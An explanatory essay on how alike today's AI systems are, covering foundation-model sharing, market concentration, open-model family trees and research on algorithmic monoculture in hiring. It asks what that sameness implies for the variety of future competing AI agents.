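# Homogenization of present-day AI systems as evidence about the convergence of future agents

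## What would the sameness of today's AI systems tell us about future agents?

Homogenization is the tendency of artificial intelligence (AI) systems to resemble one another in their components, answers and mistakes. Many AI products today are built on a few underlying models, models from competing companies often get the same questions wrong, and some researchers think the models are also becoming more alike internally. Much of the research on homogenization deals with harms that could arise now, such as every employer's software rejecting the same job applicant.

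The same findings may bear on a much longer-run question. In a multipolar future, many powerful agents (systems that pursue goals by acting in the world) would compete, with none in control of the rest. Would these agents stay varied, or would competition reduce them to one efficient type? And is the similarity of present systems early evidence about which will happen?

The answer matters morally because variety is one reason people give for preferring a multipolar future to one in which a single fixed set of values governs everything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) uses the word singleton for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, and describes the main risk of a bad one: "All the eggs are in one basket." *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, which argues for taking decentralized scenarios more seriously, likewise warns that central control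 could make one set of values permanent. Some arguments for variety are instrumental. Eric Schwitzgebel's *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) reports an argument by Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen that society gains when some people develop unusual moral visions, since a few of these may turn out to be real advances. Variety also carries a risk. *The value of moral diversity*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that a wider range of powerful actors raises the chance that one of them wants to destroy things. Other arguments treat variety as good in itself. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) compares a world of very good and very different lives with a world of equal size in which everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in the first. Most standard theories of population ethics rank the world of copies higher because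 everyone in it is at least as well off, and the essay counts this against the theories. A sceptic can reply that variety only seems good in itself because it usually helps people learn, or because it is a sensible hedge when nobody is sure what is valuable.

These arguments favour a multipolar future only if its agents stay different. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson describes two ways in which values might stop changing. One power could take over and impose its own, or decentralized competition could make the fittest values the most common. Hanson expects uniformity to arrive much faster if central bodies gain the power to regulate competition, but accepts that competition may produce it in the long run. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes a worse possibility, in which competition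 eliminates every kind of being that people care about. The number of independent powers is also a poor guide to variety. Bostrom noted that a singleton could contain an enormous range of agents with different goals, and that a world of separate agents who all came to accept the same values would amount to a singleton.

### Foundation models and their insides

Today's AI systems are alike partly because of how companies make them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that a developer trains on broad data and that people can then adapt to many uses. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains the model on an enormous body of text, using a task that needs no human labelling, such as guessing the missing word in a sentence. Developers use this task because a model that does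 it well picks up a great deal about language and the world. In post-training, the developer trains the model further towards the behaviour it wants, such as following instructions or declining dangerous requests. Other companies then build on the result, so a legal research assistant and a shop's customer-service bot may be the same model with different instructions.

Bommasani and colleagues described this homogenization as the latest stage of a longer trend. Machine learning had spread the same learning algorithms across many applications, and from around 2010 deep learning spread the same network architectures (the arrangement of a model's parts). With foundation models, developers began to share the trained model itself. By 2021 almost all leading language systems were adaptations of a few such models. Every system built on one of these models could benefit from improvements to it, but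 also inherited its flaws.

Inside a model, every input becomes a list of numbers, which researchers call its representation. Comparing two models' lists number by number is of little use, because the lists may have different lengths and nothing fixes what each position stands for. Researchers can instead compare which inputs each model puts close together. If two models both place a photograph of a beagle near one of a spaniel and far from one of a lorry, their representations are similar in that respect. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of similarity representational alignment. Representational similarity is a clearer name, because "alignment" in AI safety concerns whether a system does what people want.

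### Five ways of being alike

Two systems can be alike in their components, decisions, errors, internal representations or goals. Software that screens job applications can illustrate all five.

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on algorithms that share major components. For example, two employers might license the same screening tool, or use different tools trained on the same data. Their decisions are alike if they invite the same people to interview. Outcome homogenization occurs when the same people receive bad results from many decision-makers more often than they would if the decisions were independent. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) separates the two concepts to test whether monoculture leads to outcome homogenization. Sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike. Sharing a foundation model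 did not always do so, which surprised the researchers, and the method of adapting the model made a large difference.

Two good screening tools will agree whenever both are right, so shared errors are better evidence of similarity than shared decisions. Suppose each tool wrongly rejects one suitable applicant in ten. If the errors were independent, both tools would reject about one suitable applicant in a hundred. If both reject five in a hundred, the errors are correlated. This conclusion depends on the null model, which is the assumption about what independent errors would look like. Some applications may be hard for any tool to judge, and if the null model doesn't account for this, ordinary difficulty will look like similarity between the tools.

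Representations, which concern the applications a tool treats as similar before it reaches a decision, are further removed from anything an applicant would notice. A screening tool has little that could be called a goal, but an agent that acts over long periods may pursue certain outcomes across many situations, and two such agents may or may not pursue the same ones. The moral argument about variety depends mostly on goals, and similarity at other levels, such as representations, is at best indirect evidence about them.

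A small experiment shows how little one level can reveal about another. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares neural networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network takes the coordinates of a point and returns that point's colour, so the full picture records its output for every possible input. Nobody could obtain such a record for a large language model. One network came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search that had arrived at an image of a skull. Another was conventionally trained to produce the same skull. The paper then displays the activity of every internal unit as its own image, to show how each network puts the picture together.

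The two networks produced the same outputs, but their internal representations differed radically. The evolved network came close to handling each regularity once, in one place, and kept distinct features separate. The conventionally trained network had split single concepts into disconnected pieces and mixed them with unrelated ones. Kumar and colleagues present this as a toy domain, and it cannot show how often large models differ in the same way. It is still a counterexample to the idea that identical behaviour requires similar representations. Any argument that infers shared representations from shared answers, or shared goals from either, therefore needs further support.

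### Likeness at one time, and growing likeness

Homogeneity is how alike systems are at one time, while convergence is an increase in likeness, either over time or as systems become more capable. Each can occur without the other, though people often confuse them. A dozen products built on one foundation model might be nearly identical at launch and exactly as alike five years later, which would be high homogeneity without convergence.

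Huh and colleagues, who proposed that models are converging on a shared statistical picture of reality, found the reverse, a clear rise from a low level. They compared models trained on text with models trained on images, using pictures and their captions. The more capable the language model, the more it agreed with the vision models about which items were close together. Yet the agreement reached only 0.16, on a scale where 1 would mean that two models gave every item exactly the same set of nearest neighbours. The researchers left open whether the remaining gap was mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

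Changes in how similar AI systems are to one another are more useful for forecasting than their similarity at any one time, but it matters whether similarity rises with time or with capability. Similarity may rise over the years because companies start copying one another, and fall again when they stop. A rise with capability looks more relevant to future agents, which would presumably be more capable than present systems. Even then, extrapolating the trend assumes that whatever caused it will continue.

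### Common origin and common optimum

Biologists have long faced a similar problem, because animals can resemble one another either through shared ancestry or because they evolved similar traits separately. A bat's wing and a human arm contain the same basic set of bones because both species inherited their forelimbs from a shared ancestor. *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits* describes such inherited likeness as the kind that biologists use to work out which animals belong together. Squid and human eyes are both built like a camera, but their last common ancestor had no image-forming eye, so the two lineages evolved this design separately. The match is incomplete, though. *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system* notes that light reaches a squid's photoreceptors directly, while in vertebrates it first passes through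 several layers of cells.

The same contrast applies to AI. Likeness has a common origin when it comes from shared models, data or methods, or from copying, such as distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. It reflects a common optimum when separately made systems are alike because each moved towards the same best solution. Huh and colleagues focus mostly on pressures towards a common optimum, such as the shrinking number of representations that can serve many tasks at once. They also concede that researchers' shared preferences and the available hardware may have pushed models in the same direction.

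Similarity among today's AI systems supports a forecast about agents with different origins only if it comes from a common optimum. If unrelated developers using different data and methods keep reaching the same solution, the cause lies in the problem and will also affect a new agent that faces it. But if two models are alike because their developers trained them on the same web pages, we have no reason to expect an agent with a different history to resemble them. The similarity of present models is weak evidence by itself, because shared data and copying would make them alike whether or not a single best solution exists. Similarity that persists across large differences in data, method and developer would be much stronger evidence.

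Even if today's AI systems have converged on a real common optimum, that is limited evidence about future agents. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould held that evolution depends so heavily on chance events that a second run would turn out very differently, while Simon Conway Morris argued that it would repeat itself. *Convergent TP53 loss and evolvability in cancer* describes a middle view, that the outcome depends on the starting point and the environment. On that view, a solution that is best for predicting text and satisfying customers need not be best for agents competing over resources. The strength of the evidence also depends on what has converged. *Convergence and Reducibility as Transferability Filters in Biomimetic Design* explains that lineages performing the same function face a real common problem but may solve it in different ways. Similarly, the fact that many AI systems translate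 French well is evidence about what people want from AI, but much weaker evidence about whether there is one best way to build a translator.

The two causes can also be hard to separate. *Genetic mechanisms involved in the evolution of the cephalopod camera eye* recounts how biologists revised their long-held view of animal eyes as a textbook case of separate evolution after researchers found the same regulatory genes, including Pax-6, behind eye formation in very different animals. Most of the genes involved in eye development are older than the split between those animals, so the camera design arose separately but relied partly on inherited genes. Two AI companies that have never exchanged a model may likewise use the same public text and published methods, and hire engineers with the same training, so their independence is a matter of degree.

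Common origin still matters if future agents descend from a few present models. Developers might adapt those models, distil them, or use them to write training data for their successors, and any of these could pass on some of what the present models share. The vertebrate forelimb shows that inherited structure can last a very long time, even when it is used for tasks as different as flying and typing. Whether goals would last as well is disputed. In a book that Hanson quotes at length, MacAskill stresses that software can be copied with high fidelity and so might carry the same values indefinitely. Hanson answers that long life does not by itself keep values fixed, because firms and nations can last for centuries while their values change, and old software often changes and decays. If inherited goals did persist, the range of values among future agents would depend heavily on which models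 became the ancestors, and the forecast would fail for agents with other origins.

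## How many AI products rest on the same few models?

Nobody has a complete count of the products built on each foundation model, partly because many vendors do not disclose which one they use. Partial counts suggest that a few developers supply most of the models in use and that the leading models change often. Both patterns matter for predicting which models, if any, future agents will descend from.

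### Why companies share models

Pretraining a model is expensive but only has to be done once, and adapting the finished model to another product costs little. Suppose pretraining costs $100 million and each adaptation costs $50,000. A hundred companies that each pretrained their own model would spend $10 billion on pretraining alone. If they all adapted a single model, they would spend $105 million in total, including pretraining. A company therefore needs a strong reason to pretrain its own.

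Prices are consistent with this pattern. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) compares what companies charge for running language models with what the models cost to train. A model that cost 1% more to train was only about 0.4% more expensive to use, which suggests that developers spread higher training costs over more customers.

How a model reaches products depends on whether its developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training. Companies such as Anthropic keep the weights private and sell access to their models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain in which one company trains the model, another may run it on its own computers, and an application sends requests to the model. Anthropic's Claude models are available from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself, so products whose makers buy from different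 suppliers may still run on the same model.

Other developers publish their weights, many of them on the model-sharing website Hugging Face, and anybody can download and alter these open-weight models. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the alterations into four types. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new data. An adapter adds a small trainable part and leaves the original weights unchanged. Quantization stores the weights less precisely so that the model needs less memory, and merging combines the weights of several models. Alibaba, for example, fine-tuned its Qwen2.5-7B model to follow instructions. Another user then quantized the fine-tuned version, and the chip company Nvidia merged the fine-tuned version with an image model from Google. A product could use any of these versions.

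### The warning of 2021

The 2021 report by Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford was the first to set out the worry about homogenization in full. Its main examples included Google's language model BERT and OpenAI's much larger GPT-3. Before 2019, pretraining on unlabelled text was one specialty among many in language research. After BERT it became the normal starting point, and Google Search, which has four billion users, came to use BERT as one of its signals.

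The researchers also worried about the flaws that products inherit from a shared model. A foundation model's abilities emerge during training and are not written in by hand. GPT-3, for example, could attempt a new task from a written description alone, although nobody had trained it to do so or expected it. Flaws can emerge in the same way, so products may inherit some that nobody has noticed.

### Who supplies the models in use

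The OECD's 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Far fewer offer the best quality available at some price. Their number rose from 2 to 8 in three years, and models typically held that position for only a few months. This measure includes cheap models, so it is an imperfect guide to how many organisations train the most capable ones. Counts of developers can also exaggerate how many models have separate origins. Demirer and colleagues found 85 model creators by December 2025, but they included companies that modify somebody else's open model.

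Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* gives the business of running language models a score of 4,558 in early 2023 and 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, while China's DeepSeek went from nothing to 13% within 18 months. The four largest firms still had 81% of the market, down from about 95%. The study calls this "moderately concentrated", although the 2023 US merger guidelines treat any score above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

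Demirer and colleagues looked at business use through OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to hundreds of models. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share there at some point in 2025. But OpenRouter has just under 1% of the market, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), and its customers may be unusually willing to switch, since easy switching is much of what the service offers. Demirer and colleagues also used data from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, but it did not yet sell Anthropic's models in the period they studied.

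Investors' estimates cover more of the market but deserve more suspicion. According to New Space Economy, Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on language models in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%.

Consumers use a different mix. According to Sensor Tower figures reported by Sensemaker, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek account for nearly 90% of the time people spend in AI assistant apps, but ChatGPT's share of users fell below 50% for the first time in March 2026. *Three Bets on AIs Future* (2026), an analysis by business-school researchers, puts Claude's share of the mobile market in December 2025 at less than 0.5% and Gemini's at about 12.5%. Claude still earned 61% more mobile revenue than Gemini. App data omit AI features inside other products, such as search engines and word processors.

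Consumer use may not even be spreading out. Fideres' *The AI Boom Is Following a Familiar Script* reports that the combined share of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rose from around 85% in 2025 to roughly 91% in 2026. But many people use more than one assistant. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a small survey of people who were probably keener on technology than most, 82% of active users reported using at least two.

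### Family trees of open-weight models

Developers who upload an altered model to Hugging Face can record which model they started from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg used these records to draw family trees from a dataset of 1.86 million models. One tree begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 146 derivatives. Eighteen of these come directly from IBM's model, and the other 128 all descend from just two of those eighteen.

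Wei and colleagues built a larger network from data collected in February 2026. It contains 61,386 base models and more than 600,000 derivatives, or about ten for each base. A small minority of models have a great many descendants, but most have few or none. The largest connected group holds 43.7% of the models in the network. It combines several families, including those of BERT, GPT-2 and one of the Qwen models, because a merged model has several parents and so joins trees that began separately.

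*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives the clearest picture of which language models people build on. It tracked about 1,500 major models. In February 2026, 69% of new derivatives were built on Alibaba's Qwen family and 11% on Meta's Llama. By March, people had downloaded Qwen models 942 million times, about twice the figure for Llama and nearly half of all downloads in the study.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports a figure that seems to conflict with this. Qwen and DeepSeek together accounted for only 14% of recent downloads in the year to August 2025. This is partly because the data include image, speech and video models, and end before much of Qwen's growth. The ranking also credits each download to whoever uploaded the file. Groups that repackage other developers' models received more than 22% of recent downloads, and some of those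 files were probably Qwen or DeepSeek models.

Downloads are only a rough guide to use. A company can download a model once and serve millions of customers with it, while automated software tests may download the same small model every day. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) examined publicly accessible servers running open models. From July 2025, the most common model on them was SmolLM2-135M, a tiny model from Hugging Face. Use on OpenRouter was also less concentrated than the family trees suggest. *State of AI* (2026) found that by late 2025 no single open model had more than a quarter of the open-model traffic there.

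The trees are also incomplete, because they depend on developers declaring a parent model, and a developer who distilled another model may not declare it. Laufer and colleagues also had to treat two sizes of Qwen1.5 as the roots of unrelated families, although both came from Alibaba.

### What replaced BERT and GPT-3

In 2022, BERT and GPT-3 were the standard examples of dominant models. Among open-weight language models, at least three families have since held the lead. The French company Mistral supplied the base for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023, according to Lambert and Brand's data. Llama peaked at 44% in August 2024, after Meta released Llama 3. Qwen's rise began in earnest with Qwen 2.5 in September 2024. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025.

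Alibaba's advantage came largely from releasing many small models that are cheap to run. Six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads in February 2026 as all the models from six competing organisations. DeepSeek did better among the very largest models. Llama's decline was steepest on OpenRouter, where its share of open-model use fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August. OpenRouter supplied figures only for each month's ten most used open models, so the zero means that no Llama model was among them.

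Scientists changed models too. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles for research that used language models. Among papers that used only one model family, the share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026, when Qwen's share had reached 22.0%. The choice of model also varied by country. After adjusting for field and date, Dunivin estimates that Chinese open-weight models appeared in 37.1% of the 2026 papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation, but in only 9.2% of those with no visible link to China.

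Turnover was just as fast among closed models. Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model on OpenRouter usually held first place for only a few months. The ten most used models in late 2025 had accounted for just 20% of use four months earlier, and none had existed ten months earlier. But older versions can remain in products that already depend on them. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) examined requests to hosted open-weight models and found old and new versions in use at the same time.

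### Concentration without a lasting leader

A market can stay concentrated while its leader keeps changing. Few organisations can afford to pretrain a competitive model, which limits the number of suppliers, but users can often switch between models easily. A business that buys access to a model may have to change little in its software to try another, and somebody about to fine-tune a model can start from the newest base. Lambert and Brand suggest that a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in adoption, since people choosing an open model tend to take the best one. Each new leader can therefore gain a large share and lose it soon afterwards.

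Measures of concentration can stay the same while the leading companies change. If three companies have 60%, 30% and 10% of a market, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 4,600, and it stays at 4,600 if the first and last change places. The leaders did change during the five years of downloads that Longpre and colleagues studied. Google, Meta and OpenAI had between 40% and 60% of downloads before late 2022. Concentration then fell as thousands of people adapted the image generator Stable Diffusion, and it began to rise again in 2025, this time with DeepSeek and Qwen among the leaders.

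A new model can also become the most used without being very different from the one it replaces. Demirer and colleagues found that new models in Anthropic's Sonnet line took most of their users from earlier Sonnet models, and a new version may share much of its predecessor's data and methods.

High concentration at a single date does not show that the dominant type will persist. Many new open-weight models were derived from the same parent in August 2024, and even more were in February 2026, but the most common parent had changed from Llama to Qwen.

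The Transformer, a type of neural network, has lasted longer than any one model family. Bommasani and colleagues observed in 2021 that researchers were already using it for text, images, speech and proteins. BERT, GPT-3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 are all Transformers. Models that share this design can still behave very differently. Only tests of the models can show whether Qwen behaves much like the Llama models it displaced, because market shares and family trees don't measure behavior.

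## What happens when competing institutions use the same algorithm?

A company that buys a hiring tool hopes to choose better staff than its rivals. If the rivals buy the same tool, they all rank applicants the same way, and decisions that look separate become linked. Since 2021, researchers have studied this in mathematical models, experiments and the records of a hiring company. Their work bears on whether competition makes competitors alike, because firms in the first of these models are free to stay different.

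### Two firms and one pool of applicants

The standard model comes from *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021). Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each applicant's true value is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it, so they can only rank applicants with some error. Each firm can use a ranking by its own staff, whose errors are independent of those made by the other firm's staff, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives every user the same ranking. After both firms have chosen a method, chance decides which of them hires first. That firm takes the top applicant on its list, and the other takes the highest applicant on its own list who is still available.

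An example with three applicants, worth 2, 1 and 0 to whichever firm hires them, shows what can go wrong. The example uses the Mallows model, a standard formula for noisy rankings that the paper also uses. The model divides a ranking's probability by a number φ for each pair of applicants in the wrong order, so a higher φ means a more accurate ranking. If φ is 2 for the private rankings and 2.2 for the algorithm, a private ranking has all three applicants in the right order 38% of the time, and the algorithm's ranking does 41% of the time. The table gives the average value a firm can expect from its hire before it knows which firm will go first.

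| | Competitor uses its private ranking | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its private ranking | 1.2415 | 1.2271 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.2815 | 1.2388 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its competitor does. If the competitor uses its own private ranking, the firm gets 1.2815 with the algorithm and 1.2415 without it. If the competitor uses the algorithm, the firm gets 1.2388 with it and 1.2271 without it. Both firms therefore adopt the algorithm and get 1.2388 each, which is less than the 1.2415 each would have got if both had kept their private rankings.

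The loss comes from the second hire. When both firms switch to the algorithm, the average value of the first person hired rises from 1.429 to 1.478, because the algorithm is more accurate. But the average value of the second person falls from 1.054 to 1.000, slightly more than the gain. The second firm is now relying on a ranking that may already have led the first firm to hire the wrong person. Suppose the first firm wrongly hires the middle applicant, so that the best one is still available. A second firm with its own ranking has a 76% chance of placing the best applicant above the worst. If it uses the same algorithmic ranking that put the middle applicant first, the chance is only 69%.

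Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everybody's journey slower because each driver has a reason to take it. The firms in their model end up sharing a tool because each responds sensibly to its own situation, not because anyone forces them to or because they want to resemble each other. Both are worse off as a result. So even if competition makes agents alike, we can't conclude that the form they share is the best one for them as a group.

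### How often the trap arises, and how much it costs

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove their result under two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top applicant on either list must be worth more, on average, than the second applicant on that list. A firm hiring second then does better by hiring from a new independent ranking than by hiring the runner-up from its competitor's ranking. Second, a firm hiring second must do better when the first firm's ranking was less accurate, since a weaker competitor leaves better people behind. (The proof also needs some milder assumptions, such as that rankings approach the truth as accuracy rises.) Under these conditions, however accurate the private rankings are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm will adopt regardless of what the other does, even though the people hired would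 be worth more in total if neither adopted it.

The theorem establishes the trap only for some algorithms, and their range of accuracy can be narrow. In the case above, the trap exists only if the algorithm's φ lies between about 2.14 and 2.22. If the algorithm is more accurate, both firms gain from sharing it. If its accuracy is below this range but still better than that of the private rankings, a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm does better with its own ranking, so the two can settle on different methods. When Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated the best choices for five firms hiring in a fixed order, the first firm always used the algorithm if it was the more accurate method. The other four could end up with any combination of the two methods, depending on how accurate each method was.

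The conditions always hold in the Mallows model, and they hold for three applicants if the errors in judging them follow a bell curve. They can fail with other kinds of error, and in the Plackett–Luce ranking model it makes no difference whether equally accurate rankings are shared or independent.

The losses in the paper's examples are mostly small. In the case above, each firm loses about 0.2%. With three firms and four applicants, Kleinberg and Raghavan found average values of 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In an example with bell-curve errors, the loss was about 4%. Losses can be much larger if a bad employee costs a firm more than they contribute, because a shared algorithm can then turn an overall gain into an overall loss.

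*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that firms choosing selfishly always achieve at least half the value of the best possible arrangement, provided that no applicant has negative value and each ranking is more likely to put two applicants in the right order than the wrong one. This holds for any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings.

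The proof compares the people hired in the best arrangement with those hired when firms choose selfishly. If at least half the value in the best arrangement comes from people whom another firm would hire earlier under selfish choice, then at least half the value survives, because those people still get hired. Otherwise, more than half comes from people who would still be available when their firm's turn came. Each firm could then get at least its share of that value, on average, by switching to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be getting at least that much.

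### Measuring failure everywhere

The firms may lose little, but an applicant whom a shared tool misjudges may be rejected by all of them. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) proposed a measure of outcome homogenization from the applicant's side. It divides the observed rate at which people fail with every decision-maker by the rate expected if failures were independent, which is the product of the separate failure rates.

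Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants. If their errors were independent, all three would reject the same 0.1% of suitable applicants (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If all three instead reject the same 2%, the ratio of observed to expected joint rejections is 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20. A ratio of 1 means that joint failures are as common as independence predicts.

The ratio needs careful interpretation because its highest possible value depends on how accurate the decision-makers are. If three employers make identical decisions and each wrongly rejects 10% of suitable applicants, the ratio is 100, but if each wrongly rejects half, it is only 4. Hard cases can also raise the ratio a great deal, even when employers judge independently. Suppose a fifth of suitable applicants have unusual careers, and each employer, judging independently, wrongly rejects half of these people and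 nobody else. Each employer's error rate is still 10%, but all three reject the same eighth of the unusual applicants, which is 2.5% of all suitable applicants, so the ratio is 25.

### Sharing data and sharing models

In their experiments on shared data, Bommasani and colleagues trained models to predict different things about the same people. One dataset covered 1,000 German credit contracts. One model predicted whether a loan was good, and another predicted whether it exceeded a certain size. Another dataset came from US census surveys, and its models predicted employment, income relative to the poverty line, and health insurance. In one version of the experiment, all the models trained on the same records, while in the other, each trained on its own random sample of the same size.

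Both versions had nearly identical error rates, so checking each model's accuracy would not have revealed a difference. But the models that shared records generally failed the same individuals more often. This difference disappeared as the samples grew, since large random samples from one source are much alike anyway. In the census data, the ratio for individuals was also higher than the ratio for racial groups, which stayed near 1, so an audit that only compared groups would have missed most of the effect.

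*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains how shared data can have this effect and when developers can avoid it. Training usually involves some randomness, so two models trained on the same data can differ. If one misjudges somebody because of an unlucky training run, the other may not. But if the data include nobody like that person, every model trained on the data may fail in the same way. If a group makes up one person in 1,000, a random dataset of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including none of its members, and a dataset of 3,000 has a 5% chance. Two companies whose own engineers train separate models can therefore misjudge the same people if the companies bought the same records.

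To study shared foundation models, Bommasani and colleagues used photographs of celebrities to build pairs of models, with one model in each pair detecting earrings and the other necklaces. They trained some pairs from scratch and built others on CLIP, a foundation model for images. The pairs trained from scratch failed together more often, although the researchers had expected the opposite because the models built on CLIP had more in common. They suspect that models trained only on the celebrity photographs picked up quirks of that collection, and that CLIP's much broader training protected against this.

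The team also compared ways of adapting a foundation model. Probing leaves the foundation model unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on top of it, while fine-tuning adjusts the whole model. Probing produced more shared failure than fine-tuning for both images and text, which fits the idea that sharing more of a model leads to more similar outcomes. But for text, a method that left 99.92% of the foundation model's numbers unchanged gave results about as homogeneous as those of fine-tuning. The proportion of a model that two products share is thus a poor guide to how often they will fail together.

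### Commercial systems that people already use

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) used records of how commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Baidu performed on eleven datasets between 2020 and 2022. Three competing systems were tested on each dataset. The tasks were recognizing spoken commands, reading facial expressions and judging whether text was positive or negative. On every dataset, all three systems failed on the same example more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The table shows five of the eleven datasets, with the 2022 ratio calculated from the published error rates.

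| Dataset and task | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong if independent | All three wrong in fact | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT (speech) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 4.9 |
| FLUENT (speech) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% | about 260 |
| FER+ (faces) | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% | 4.1 |
| WAIMAI (text) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |
| IMDB (text) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3.0 |

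The ratio for FLUENT is over fifty times the ratio for DIGIT, mainly because the systems made far fewer errors on FLUENT. This doesn't mean that the systems were fifty times as alike, since on both datasets both competitors also failed on more than half of the items that the best system got wrong.

The systems' shared failures also tended to persist when one system improved. Items that both competitors had also failed made up 27% of the improving system's earlier errors, but only about 10% of the errors it corrected. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system improved on WAIMAI and corrected 78 items that all three systems had got wrong. But it also began to fail on 78 others that both competitors already got wrong, so the number of shared failures stayed the same. People whom every system fails may therefore wait a long time to benefit from improvements.

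It is less clear why the systems failed together. The companies disclosed too little for Toups and colleagues to test whether shared data or components were responsible. Difficulty explains some of the shared failures. Ten people had labelled each face in FER+, and the systems were more likely to fail together on faces that these people labelled differently. But the systems also failed together on some faces that all or most of the labellers agreed on. Difficulty alone would explain the results only if about a quarter of all items were roughly three and a half times as hard as average, which the researchers considered extreme.

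A comparison with doctors suggests that shared algorithms don't explain all joint failures. Two models and two dermatologists judged 656 photographs of skin lesions. Both pairs failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent, the doctors more so than the models. On images that both doctors got right, the models failed together almost exactly as often as independent errors would predict. However, the models failed together most often on the darkest skin, while the doctors' joint failures did not vary significantly with skin tone.

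### One hiring vendor, 156 employers

The best evidence from real hiring decisions comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses 4.2 million applications from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to pick out people who played like that employer's current employees. These were not the large language models that other researchers have tested in simulated hiring. On average, pymetrics's models rejected 41.8% of applications, which a human was then unlikely to look at.

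Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four. If each position had rejected people independently at the average rate, the figure would have been about 3%. Among people who applied to ten, 4% were rejected from all ten, also more than independence predicts. Few of these people were assessed by the same model twice. Most were assessed by different models from one vendor, pymetrics. These models used largely the same information about each applicant, because pymetrics kept applicants' game results and reused them for 330 days.

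When the researchers ran a sample of about 940 applicants through 495 models, even the least successful applicant received recommendations from 52. But in a simulation where people applied more widely than they had in reality, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

The researchers also reanalysed an earlier study that had sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies, which did not all use one vendor. The pattern of rejections was close to what independent decisions would produce, and they interpret this as evidence that the excess at pymetrics comes from centralized screening. But the earlier study made its fictional applicants about equally appealing, which weakens the comparison because the companies had few real differences to agree about. Real applicants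 vary, and separate employers would probably agree on some of them without sharing a vendor. We therefore can't tell from the pymetrics data how much of the repeated rejection of the same people was caused by the shared vendor.

### Is it harmful?

Some researchers accept that shared algorithms make decisions more alike but dispute how much harm this does. In hiring, if the number of jobs stays the same, so does the number of people left without one. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models this with many firms and applicants. Each firm makes an offer to every applicant who scores above a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. When firms score applicants independently, each applicant has several chances to clear the cutoff, so firms have to set it higher to avoid hiring too many people. A shared algorithm gives each applicant only one score, so firms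 can set a lower cutoff. The same number of people find jobs in both cases, but some of them are different people.

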